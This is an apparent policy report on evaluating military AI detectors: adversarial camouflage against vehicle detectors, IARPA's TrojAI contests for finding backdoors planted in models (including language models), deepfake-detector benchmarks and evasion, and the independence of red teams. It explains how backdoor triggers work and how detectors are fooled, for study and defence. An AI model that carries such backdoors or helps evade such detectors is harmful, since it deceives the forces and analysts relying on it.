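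When Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases in June 2025, video showed tyres on some of the bombers they attacked. The footage doesn't establish whether tyres affect AI detectors, because human pilots were guiding drones by video link. Ukraine's security service said some drones relied on AI after losing their signal, but it did not say whether tyres affected them.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such deception is rare. An army that can fool an enemy's detector has good reason to keep this secret, and the enemy may never learn what its detector missed.

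### How much these attacks matter

Zhang and colleagues at RAND judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. When DARPA launched SABER, it held that the risk in the field is largely unknown. Both can be right, because research papers could exaggerate the risk even if nobody knows how large it is.

RAND is probably right about computed patches on moving vehicles. Its desert trial, the small effects that Shrestha and colleagues measured on detectors, and the difficulty of making one pattern work from many views all support its position. The results of Du and colleagues are a reason to worry about vehicles that stay in one place under a predictable camera. RAND's report accepts this in part, saying that large patches might suit targets that rarely move. Radar is closer to DARPA's description. The RAND test used simulated reflectors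 on 1990s images, and no public trial has tested a physical attack on a fielded military radar detector.

A field trial could narrow the disagreement by testing a detector already in service against bare trucks, trucks under plain tarpaulins and trucks covered in patterns computed to hide them. The drone would vary its height and angle as it does on real missions, and the testers would record the longest time each truck went undetected. If the computed pattern did no better than the tarpaulin, RAND's view would be much stronger. If the pattern kept trucks undetected for minutes at a time, and a new pattern did the same after the blue team retrained the detector, RAND's reassurance would no longer hold for that detector.

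SABER may supply some of this evidence, although its published plan includes no commitment to compare computed patterns with a tarpaulin. Captured equipment would also help, because if an enemy keeps paying to print these patterns for its trucks after its own tests and losses, it presumably thinks they work.

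## Testing detectors of fake media and tampered models

Fake videos and tampered AI models are computer files, so an evaluator can run 20 competing detectors on the same thousand files and repeat the test a month later, without the road, drone and decent weather that a test of a truck detector needs. Most public tests of fake-media and tampered-model detectors are therefore contests. One side makes fakes or tampered models, the other writes software to detect them, and an evaluator scores the software on test files its developers have not seen.

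### One round of TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 for buyers who want to know whether a finished model from an outside supplier contains a backdoor, but have never seen its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators built and ran the programme's contests.

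The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners produced 1,200 image classifiers for the first round, in June 2020. The models in the early rounds recognised objects such as traffic signs against street scenes. Across the programme, about half the models had a backdoor. A typical early backdoor made the model mistake one sign for another whenever a coloured polygon appeared in the picture.

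The evaluators also had to keep ordinary faults from looking like tampering. A badly trained model may consistently confuse two signs, which is hard to distinguish from a backdoor. So the evaluators set a minimum accuracy for the models and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples.

The evaluators published 1,000 of the models for contestants to practise on. They kept back 100 for the test and another 100 as a holdout set.

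Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file and sent it to NIST. NIST's server first ran the file on a few practice models to catch software faults, then on the sequestered test models, with the network switched off. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams never received the test models because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce an automatic tool.

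NIST then posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and the team had to wait before submitting again. The server also ran each detector on the practice models. A detector that scores much better on the practice models than on the sequestered ones has probably learned the quirks of the practice set.

A team learns something about a secret test set each time it sees its score. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, each of which would classify 80 percent of models correctly in the long run. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will probably score about 87 percent on a test of 100 models by luck alone. Running that version once on the holdout set would show whether it was really better.

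### What the rounds found

Over four years the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the contests, including object detectors, language models and software for spotting malicious files. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could delete, move or relabel a detection, or add a false one. In one example, a zebra disappeared from the detector's results. A similar backdoor could make a military detector miss a truck.

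The teams developed two main ways of finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal values without running the model. It is quick, and it worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious error to find the change in the input that causes it. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach. Many versions look for a compact patch, so they have more trouble finding a trigger that tints the whole picture.

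False alarms were a major problem throughout. Models can pick up weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". An enemy may be able to exploit a natural trojan as easily as a planted one, so the buyer would want to know about it, but a contest whose answer key lists only planted backdoors will count finding it as a false alarm. The buyer also needs to know which kind it is, because a planted backdoor is a reason to stop trusting the supplier, while a natural one may only be a reason to retrain the model.

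Success with one type of model did not reliably predict success with another. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took a lot of work. An army that wants to check a radar detector should therefore ask for results on radar detectors.

The later rounds also had much smaller test sets. The language-model round of April 2024 had 12 models for practice and 12 for the test, and those 24 took up more storage than the first round's 1,200. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors and a detector found all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39 percent, by the same formula used for a run of failed attacks.

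The programme later added rounds on removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the teams could reduce the threat but could not be sure a repaired model was clean. Repair also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem because the number of possible triggers is so large.

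TrojAI probably made the detector's job easier than it would be in service. Contestants had a large set of practice models, which an enemy would not supply. The programme also mostly left out the search for poisoned training data, a task existing methods had done badly at with military pictures. The evaluators could introduce harder backdoors in a new round, but they weren't trying to beat one particular detector, as an enemy with a copy of it would.

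### Who makes the fakes

Contests over fake media use the same format, but the evaluator needs a supply of convincing fakes. Researchers at Syracuse University have been making them since 2020, when the university won a DARPA subcontract worth $830,958. Military Times' *ROTC students are helping the military defend against AI deepfakes* (2025) describes some of these fakes, including a picture of a bomb blast in Kyiv and a false CNN story about drones over Syracuse. The laboratory uses them to develop detection tools, with help from officer cadets. One cadet is training a detector on videos of himself so that it can recognise when someone else is using his face on a video call. An army could do the same for its senior commanders, since it can film them as often as it needs to.

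DARPA has funded this field since 2016, first through its Media Forensics programme and from 2020 through Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor. SemaFor's researchers looked for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings, as well as statistical traces. They also tried to work out where a fake came from and why someone had made it. In March 2024, DARPA announced in *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* that the technology was ready to leave the laboratory. A year later it handed SemaFor's open competition to the Digital Safety Research Institute, a non-government body that tests products, according to Biometric Update's *Advanced deepfake defenses mustering in India, US, South Korea*.

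A detector's score can depend on whether the organisers or rival teams make the fakes. In the 2026 deepfake contest at ImageCLEF, an annual series of image-analysis competitions, teams could both generate fakes and detect them. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes the work of one team, whose detector correctly identified 99 percent of the organisers' fakes but only 88 percent of those from other teams. The team thinks the score fell mainly because its rivals used different generation methods, though some may also have deliberately altered their fakes to avoid detection.

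The same team's final score was lower still, at 0.70. The two sets of fakes counted for half of that score, and the team did well on both. The other half depended on two sets that the organisers labelled as real, and the published weights imply the team averaged only about 54 percent on them. A detector that labels almost everything fake will catch most fakes, so a contest has to include plenty of genuine pictures and report the results on them separately.

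### NIST's challenge and guidance

NIST's *GenAI* challenge for 2026 includes attacks on the detectors. Its evaluators start with synthetic pictures of people who don't exist, alter some of them to mislead detectors, and check that people still find them realistic. They also swap faces and bodies or change the setting, then check the results with face-verification software. Using invented people avoids the need for real faces, but it also leaves out a useful kind of evidence. An analyst who suspects that a video of a general is fake can compare it with hours of genuine footage, which doesn't exist for an invented person.

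A separate NIST project is preparing guidance for forensic examiners who must check a detection tool before relying on it. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* recommends training detectors on older fakes and testing them on both older and newer ones. If a detector does well on the older fakes but badly on the newer ones, it has probably learned the marks of particular generators. The paper also recommends testing on poor surveillance footage and files compressed by social-media sites. Examiners should repeat the test as new kinds of fake appear and after every software update.

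NIST plans to give examiners a sample dataset, scoring software and written instructions so they can learn to build their own tests. That would suit a military unit, which could add footage from its own cameras. As of early October 2026, NIST does not appear to have published results from either project.

The guidance relies on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Like mean average precision, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it has the same weakness as a guide to performance in the field.

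Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, measured this problem with detectors of fake speech. Researchers often report results at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal, but they can find that threshold only by looking at the test answers. Schäfer and Steinebach instead set thresholds beforehand, as a user would have to. On one test set, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 91 to 65 percent. On clips from social media, the score was only 53 percent even with the threshold taken from the test answers.

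### Accuracy outside the developers' tests

*SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 published detectors of fake faces and tested 16 to see how well they coped with unfamiliar fakes. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, varied how much the tester knew about the fakes. In their "white-box" test, they made the fakes themselves with known tools and source videos; the term does not refer to an attacker's knowledge of the detector. All 16 detectors failed on real-world material, according to Biometric Update. The researchers could not include detectors whose makers keep the code secret, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products.

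For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected video, sound and pictures that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They tested nine single-medium open-source detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial ones. The vendors did not see the test material beforehand. The table shows averages for the three open-source detectors of each medium, calculated from the published results, beside the accuracy of the best commercial detector.

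| | AUC on the developers' test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Sound | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Pictures | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50 percent for video, 48 percent for sound and 45 percent for pictures, though the video figures in their table work out at about 41 percent. NIST cites a similar loss of 45 to 50 percent as the reason for its challenge. These percentages understate how much detection worsened, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector whose AUC falls by 49 percent, from 1.00 to 0.51, has lost nearly all its ability to tell fakes from genuine material.

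The commercial detectors did much better, but none reached 90 percent accuracy. The best one for pictures was hardly ever wrong when it flagged a picture as fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. An analyst could reasonably act on a flag but should not treat the lack of a flag as proof that a picture is genuine.

The material was harder than average, because people tend to check a clip only when they can't tell whether it is real. This probably makes the test more relevant to intelligence work, where analysts will also submit doubtful clips. The results for sound are less reliable, because the labelling favoured commercial detectors. When the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it contained audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake.

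Chandra and colleagues also compare the detectors with human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90 percent or more. They base this estimate on how often two of their own labellers agreed, but the labellers could both have been wrong when they agreed.

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compare detectors more directly in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*. Professional investigators tested six public tools on authentic, altered and AI-generated pictures without knowing which were which. Forensic tools, which help a person look for signs of editing, caught most of the fakes but also cast suspicion on many genuine pictures. AI classifiers missed more fakes but flagged fewer genuine pictures. The investigators did better than any of the tools. Using both types of tool together would not remove the trade-off, because an agency that acts on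 an alarm from either would get more false alarms, and one that waits for both would miss more fakes.

Average accuracy doesn't show how much some errors matter to armed forces. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, video detectors were 31 percent less accurate when only some of the faces in a video were fake, and also did worse when someone had altered an object or the location. Background music caused speech detectors to miss many more fakes. The dataset left out pictures and videos without realistic human faces, so it can't show how well detectors handle a fake like the Syracuse picture of an explosion in Kyiv.

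A genuine video can also mislead. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tested detectors on political deepfakes, gives the examples of an authentic picture with a false caption and a real news broadcast that shows a fake. If an enemy posts real footage of a missile strike from 2022 and claims the strike happened this morning, a perfect deepfake detector will correctly classify the footage as genuine. The analyst still needs to find out when and where it was filmed.

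Social-media sites also compress a video every time someone reposts it, which can remove the traces a detector relies on. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) simulated this with 10,000 videos, and every family of detectors failed in some way. Training on degraded pictures may help. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, detectors trained this way handled such pictures better, and the organisers used a private test set to check that the leading entries had not merely adapted to the public one.

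### The Pentagon's purchase from Hive

The Defense Innovation Unit chose Hive from 36 firms, Biometric Update reported in *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive*. The two-year contract was worth $2.4 million. Hive said the intelligence community would run the detector offline, on the community's own premises, to check video, images and audio. Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, told *MIT Technology Review* that generated images contain a pattern that a detector can find if it looks in the right place.

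The magazine also interviewed Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, whose team had compared Hive's detector with several others. Zhao said Hive's was better than most but not hard to evade. His team had found that altering a picture could stop the detector from flagging it as AI-generated.

Zhao's comparison gave the agencies a good reason to choose Hive over its rivals if they expected ordinary fakes. The evasion result matters if they face a foreign intelligence service that tests its fakes on a detector before releasing them. But Zhao's team studied art, so its results do not give a miss rate for battlefield video.

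Chandra and colleagues also tested Hive's detectors, which scored below 90 percent, as did those of the other six companies. The public can't find out Hive's exact scores because the researchers' contracts required them to hide which company got which result. A government buyer should insist on receiving results that name each company.

Running the detector offline keeps secret material inside the agency and prevents an enemy from querying that copy. But Hive sells detection to other customers, and an enemy might practise on a similar version. The offline copy will also become outdated unless someone regularly updates it. A red team should therefore test the installed version at the threshold the analysts use, with recent fakes, deliberately altered fakes and genuine footage from the same sources.

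### Planners and analysts

A detector may classify a video correctly and still fail to prevent a bad decision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that testers should measure both whether detection works on realistic material and whether it helps people avoid harm. Two military exercises have looked at the people involved.

In a late 2025 experiment, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and communications agency showed experienced war planners a fabricated news video. The planners also had accurate reports and trustworthy analysis tools, but they repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action in a fictional region because of the video. This account comes from Reality Defender, which made the video, as reported in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*.

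Reality Defender, which sells automatic deepfake detection, concludes that armed forces urgently need it. Its account omits the number of planners and what a similar group did without the video, and it reports no attempt to give the planners a detector. The experiment suggests that a single video can outweigh better evidence, but it provides no evidence that a detector would have changed the decision. Testers could find out by randomly assigning planners to see the fake video alone, the fake video with a detector's warning, or a genuine video with a false warning. If planners in the third group rejected good intelligence, the detector would have created a new way to mislead them.

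*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute tabletop exercise about a faulty detector, which National Defense University ran in September 2023. In the scenario, analysts had used a fictional tool called FakeFinder to check a politically explosive video. Participants played an incident team at an intelligence agency, including a data scientist, a senior analyst and a deputy director. They first received a report that the tool performed badly, and then news that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was imminent.

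The student playing the senior analyst distrusted FakeFinder and tried to get more time for people to check its results. Under pressure, the group went ahead with the intelligence anyway. The intelligence was wrong, and the president's adviser in the scenario rebuked them. Since the organisers wrote the scenario to teach this lesson, the outcome doesn't measure how often real teams would make the same mistake.

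The fault in the tool was based on a real finding. In 2021 IQT, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, red-teamed the leading open-source models from a public deepfake-detection contest. One model was six times as likely to label a genuine video as fake when the face was East Asian as when it was white.

A difference like this changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose one video in ten is fake and the detector catches 90 percent of the fakes. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine videos of white people, 83 percent of its alarms about them are correct. If it wrongly flags 12 percent of genuine videos of East Asian people, that figure falls to 45 percent. An analyst watching for a crisis over Taiwan would need the second figure, which an overall accuracy score would not show.

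### How contests compare with field exercises

A contest is much cheaper to repeat than a field exercise and can include many examples of rare cases. But it usually omits the analyst, the data link and the time pressure, so a good score is weak evidence that a headquarters would make the right decision. The NATO experiment included all three but had only one reported video.

Contest results can also go out of date even if the detector doesn't change. Chandra and colleagues found that two open-source video detectors were about 21 percent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technology behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Retraining on recent material reduced the gap to about 5 percent. Their collection dates from 2024, so a buyer in late 2026 should not rely on it alone. Field results usually stay valid longer, because a truck looks much the same from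 one year to the next.

Evaluators need to add new fakes to the test set regularly and report results by the age of the fakes, because even a secret test set goes out of date. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of the fakes from 2024, 90 percent of those from 2025 and 60 percent of those from the past three months. With equal numbers of each, its overall score is 82 percent. That may look tolerable, but the detector could miss about 40 percent of the fakes an enemy makes with a current generator.

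However often the evaluators update the collection, it will lack some fakes, because a foreign intelligence service may have a generator that nobody outside it has seen. A red team can imitate this by building or adapting a generator and keeping its output out of all the training data. The team could then slip a few of its fake videos into a staff exercise, among many more genuine ones, and record the detector's output and what the staff did next.

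## Who should run the tests

The company that built a detector knows it best, but it also has the most to lose if a red team finds a serious weakness. Outsiders have less to lose, but they know less about the system. A red team can also be independent in one way and not in another. Armies often ask simply whether a team is independent, but it helps to ask who chooses it, who pays it, who controls its access to the system, and who controls its report.

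A buying office that chooses the team can pick a lenient one, and an office that pays the team can give the next contract to somebody else. Whoever controls access can put the weakest part of the system off limits, and whoever controls the report can delay it or soften its summary. If an army hires university researchers to attack its truck detector and lets them write whatever they like, but forbids tests at night because the thermal camera is unreliable, their report will be too favourable even if they are completely honest.

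### How eight possible testers compare

The table gives the usual answers for the United States. A contract or an order can change most of them.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Who controls access | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Buying office's team | Buying office | Buying office | Buying office and developer | Buying office |
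| Military red team | Often the buying office | Its own service, sometimes with the buying office's money | The system's owner | Its own service and the system's owner |
| Operational test office | The law, or the office itself | The defence budget | The office, which has legal rights to data | The office, which reports to the defence secretary and Congress |
| Federally funded research centre | Its government sponsor | Its sponsor | Its sponsor | Usually its sponsor |
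| Contractor | The client | The client | The client | The client |
| University | Itself or a funder | Grants | Developer or government | Usually itself, unless secrecy rules apply |
| Ally | Both governments | Its own government | The host government | Both governments |

The operational test office comes closest to independence on all four counts. US law also limits developers' role in the most important tests. In a major weapons programme, the contractor's employees may help conduct the operational test only in jobs they would also do when the forces use the system in combat. A buying office is more independent than the developer, but a manager who has defended a detector's budget for three years may be reluctant to accept evidence that a tarpaulin defeats it.

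A military red team knows how enemies fight but may know little about AI. The Army's usual red team, the Threat Systems Management Office, had never tested a system "from a counter-AI perspective" when Bastian, now the manager of SABER, spoke to AFCEA. He thought the necessary skills and tools might take another couple of years to develop.

Federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute, which ran the drone wargame, are non-profit organisations that work mainly for government sponsors under long-term contracts. They don't sell detectors, so they have no product to protect, but they depend heavily on their sponsors. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered an end to all contractor support for its operational test office within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That support came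 from another such centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses. There is no public evidence that the order was a reaction to the institute's findings, but analysts who have bad news for a sponsor now know that their contract can be ended within days.

A contractor's incentives depend on what else it sells. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, which are developing attacks for SABER, also build weapons. Such a firm could end up testing a detector that belongs to a rival or to its best customer. SABER reduces the problem by having a government team carry out the attacks.

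University teams are independent in almost every respect, but they depend on others for access to military detectors, which is one reason academics mostly attack public models. An ally pays its own team, so the host country can't threaten the team's budget. An ally that plans to buy the same detector has a good reason to look hard for faults, but one that relies on the host for intelligence may be reluctant to criticize it.

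### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements change what testers report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could cause heavy pollution must hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions each year. An audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams must renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file inaccurate reports. Even so, audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

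*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants in each region, chosen at random, entered a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the work and a modest profit. An independent technical agency then repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

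Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

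Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered. They found some weaker, non-experimental evidence that the pay for accuracy helped by itself. An army that copied only the central fund could not count on the same result.

The repeat visits would also be harder to copy. A second agency can take the same reading at the same chimney, but when a red team reports that it found no way to hide a truck, there is no reading to repeat. The team may be right, or it may have been lazy or unlucky. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An army could secretly give the red team a version of the detector with a known blind spot, for example one trained without any pictures of trucks from behind. If the team misses that blind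 spot, its clean report on the real version is much weaker evidence that the detector works.

The army should also be careful what it rewards, because an outside team can be biased against a detector just as an inside team can be biased in its favour. The bonus in Gujarat was for accuracy, whereas a bonus for each successful attack would encourage a red team to exaggerate. Even without a bonus, a contractor who hopes for a larger follow-up contract has the same temptation, as does a university group that expects a journal to prefer successful attacks.

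### Guards, airport screeners and a war game

Security exercises at American nuclear plants are a closer parallel to red-teaming. Guards must periodically defend their plant against a mock attack, supervised by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half the plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned of a conflict of interest. Among other safeguards, the commission designed and judged the exercises itself and barred attackers from exercises at the plants where they worked. In 2005 Congress told the commission to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

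There is no good public evidence that Wackenhut's mock attackers went easy on its guards. But a separate case at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee that Wackenhut also guarded, shows how such a test can go wrong. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two of four mock attacks in June 2003. When they won all four, the site manager became suspicious. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly before the test, and judged the results unreliable.

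A blue team that learned the red team's plan could add pictures of the new camouflage to the detector's training data the week before the exercise, and the detector would pass. The Y-12 manager noticed a similar problem because he had a prediction to compare with the result. An army can get the same protection if the red team writes down, before the exercise, how often it expects each attack to work, and the army investigates if the detector does far better than predicted.

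Testers from outside the chain of command can more easily arrange a surprise test. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sent testers through airport checkpoints with hidden mock weapons and explosives, without warning the screeners. In June 2015 ABC News reported that the testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for their success rate is 88 to 99 percent, so 70 attempts were enough to leave little doubt that the screening had serious problems. John Roth, the inspector general, later told Congress that the results were consistent across eight airports and that technology, procedures and human error had all contributed to the failures.

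The agency that ran the checkpoints already had its own covert testers. The published figures don't allow a fair comparison of the two sets of tests, so it isn't clear from them whether the agency's testers were too gentle. But the figures do show that an internal programme can exist for years without fixing a serious weakness. The outside tests didn't fix it quickly either. In 2017 ABC News reported that the failure rate in a new round was still around 80 percent.

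The inspector general worked for the same department as the screeners but not for the agency that employed them. He chose his own testers and targets and reported to Congress as well as to the department. A military tester can probably be independent enough in the same way while working inside the defence ministry.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that cost the US military about $250 million, shows what can happen when the organisers control what the red side may do. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The controllers refloated the fleet, forbade Van Riper to shoot down aircraft carrying troops and made him expose some of his air defences. He gave up directing the red force partway through.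 The military later acknowledged in its own report that the constraints had effectively scripted the ending.

Restarting the game was defensible because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise their part. But the second half could no longer show whether the American plan would survive a determined enemy, and Van Riper objected to any claim that it had. If a red team blinds a detector in the first hour of a week-long exercise, the referee should record that result and let the team continue with other attacks. The referee should put the later results in a separate table and list the new restrictions above it.

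### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress established DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, in 1983, after scandals over weapons that the services had tested badly. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives two examples, the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate approved the new office by 91 votes to 5.

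DOT&E oversees tests more than it runs them. It approves test plans, observes the fieldwork of the services' own test organisations, and writes its own evaluations. Its *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for 2021 said that the office relied on the services' cyber red teams to imitate enemy states and that high demand had stretched those teams thin. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, still calls for more red teams and more expertise in AI-based attack and defence. Even an independent office may end up approving a test without a red team if it has to wait for the services to lend it one.

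DOT&E reported that in 2023 its cyber assessment staff were working with research centres, national laboratories, universities and military red teams to develop ways to test AI. That work would have been a sensible starting point for testing detectors. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilian posts. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

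GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) tracks the civilian posts.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Sources differ on the office's size before the cut. Elsewhere in the same audit, as the Office of Senator Warren quotes it, GAO gives 126 authorised civilian posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff actually worked there. On any of these counts, the office lost most of its civilian posts. The cyber assessment group has since recovered nearly all of its posts, but the air and land groups, which would know most about drones and trucks, have not.

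The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons could reach troops with shortcomings nobody had documented. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for testing detectors against jamming. These warnings come from people with an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had slipped through, though missing documentation is hard to spot from outside.

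The latest annual report shows that the office still delivers unwelcome findings. In fiscal 2025 it judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to prove a decline, since a result that low would occur by chance about one year in five. The office rated testing fully adequate for 16 of 26 systems. Its reasons for marking down the rest included fielding systems before any operational test and testing versions that differed from those troops would get. It also reported that cyber testers could not access some networks, so access remains a problem even for a tester with legal authority.

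On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of these reports to people with military identity cards. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). A list of the attacks that defeat each American detector would help an enemy, but these reports were unclassified, and many had been public for years. POGO, a watchdog group, found that direct links to the reports still worked on 17 August.

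The law, as the Office of Senator Warren quotes it, requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the report that needs no special handling. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the law also requires online publication, though the quoted passage mentions only Congress. Under either reading, an army can keep attack details secret without letting the buying office control the report. It can send the full version to the commander who will use the detector and to cleared members of the legislature.

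DOT&E is therefore independent of the programmes it tests but not of the defence secretary, who cut its staff with one memo. Congress told the secretary, in Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties and to provide for support from research centres. Senator Warren's office argues that he is not complying. As of June 2026 the office was still analysing DOT&E's workload, so the size it needs remains open to dispute.

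### Rules the Pentagon can waive

Most detectors may never come under DOT&E oversight. The office chooses programmes mainly because they are expensive, attract strong interest in Congress or the Pentagon, or provide a critical military capability. Hive's $2.4 million contract would not qualify on cost. Programmes bought through faster routes also get less oversight. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which the Pentagon uses to field equipment quickly. Staff told GAO that the services might choose this route to avoid some tests.

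The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 loosened the rules further by creating a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring that are not set by law (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The law requires operational tests of major weapons before full production. But the department's manual on testing AI is only policy, as is its directive that DOT&E evaluate the autonomous weapons it oversees against realistic enemy action. The board could presumably waive parts of both. A truck detector bought outside a major programme might then have no sequestered test set and no outside red team. As of early October 2026, there is no public sign that the board has waived these requirements for a detector.

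The strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. The deadline doesn't directly apply to object detectors, which aren't frontier models, but meeting it could take up the time of the same testers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum assigned no office or money to this work.

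They support removing old barriers but object to doing so without replacing them. Hegseth has defended the wider policy by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument deserves to be taken seriously, because troops without a detector may also die while testing is delayed. It is reasonable to field a detector before anyone has tested every attack, as long as the troops know which attacks remain untested, but the need for speed doesn't justify letting the buying office decide that nobody should test the detector.

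Congress has also ordered a pilot test group inside the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that bought Hive's detector. DOT&E reviewed a draft plan in April 2025 and listed the pilot as still in progress in its latest annual report. Testers who work in the same office as the buyers could catch problems before the office signs a contract. But they would share a boss with the people who want to sign it, so someone else should choose which of their results to check.

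### The case for insiders

The developer's engineers can often find a fault in an afternoon that would take an outside team a month. They may know, for example, that most of the training pictures were taken in summer, that one camera overheats, or that somebody lowered the threshold before the last demonstration. They can also repair a fault the same day they find it. A university team that discovered the overheating camera would have to write a report and wait for clearance to send it, and the report might still go unread.

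Red teams also need early access. GAO found in December 2025 that leading companies involve testers from the start of a project and test in repeated cycles, while the Pentagon's policies do not consistently require this. Jamison (2025), in *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*, counts 13 recommendations, including that testers help shape the plan for buying a system. A red team that joins at the design stage can point out that a camera's resolution is too low to tell a truck from a shed. If the team discovers this only at the final test, the military might have to replace the whole fleet's cameras.

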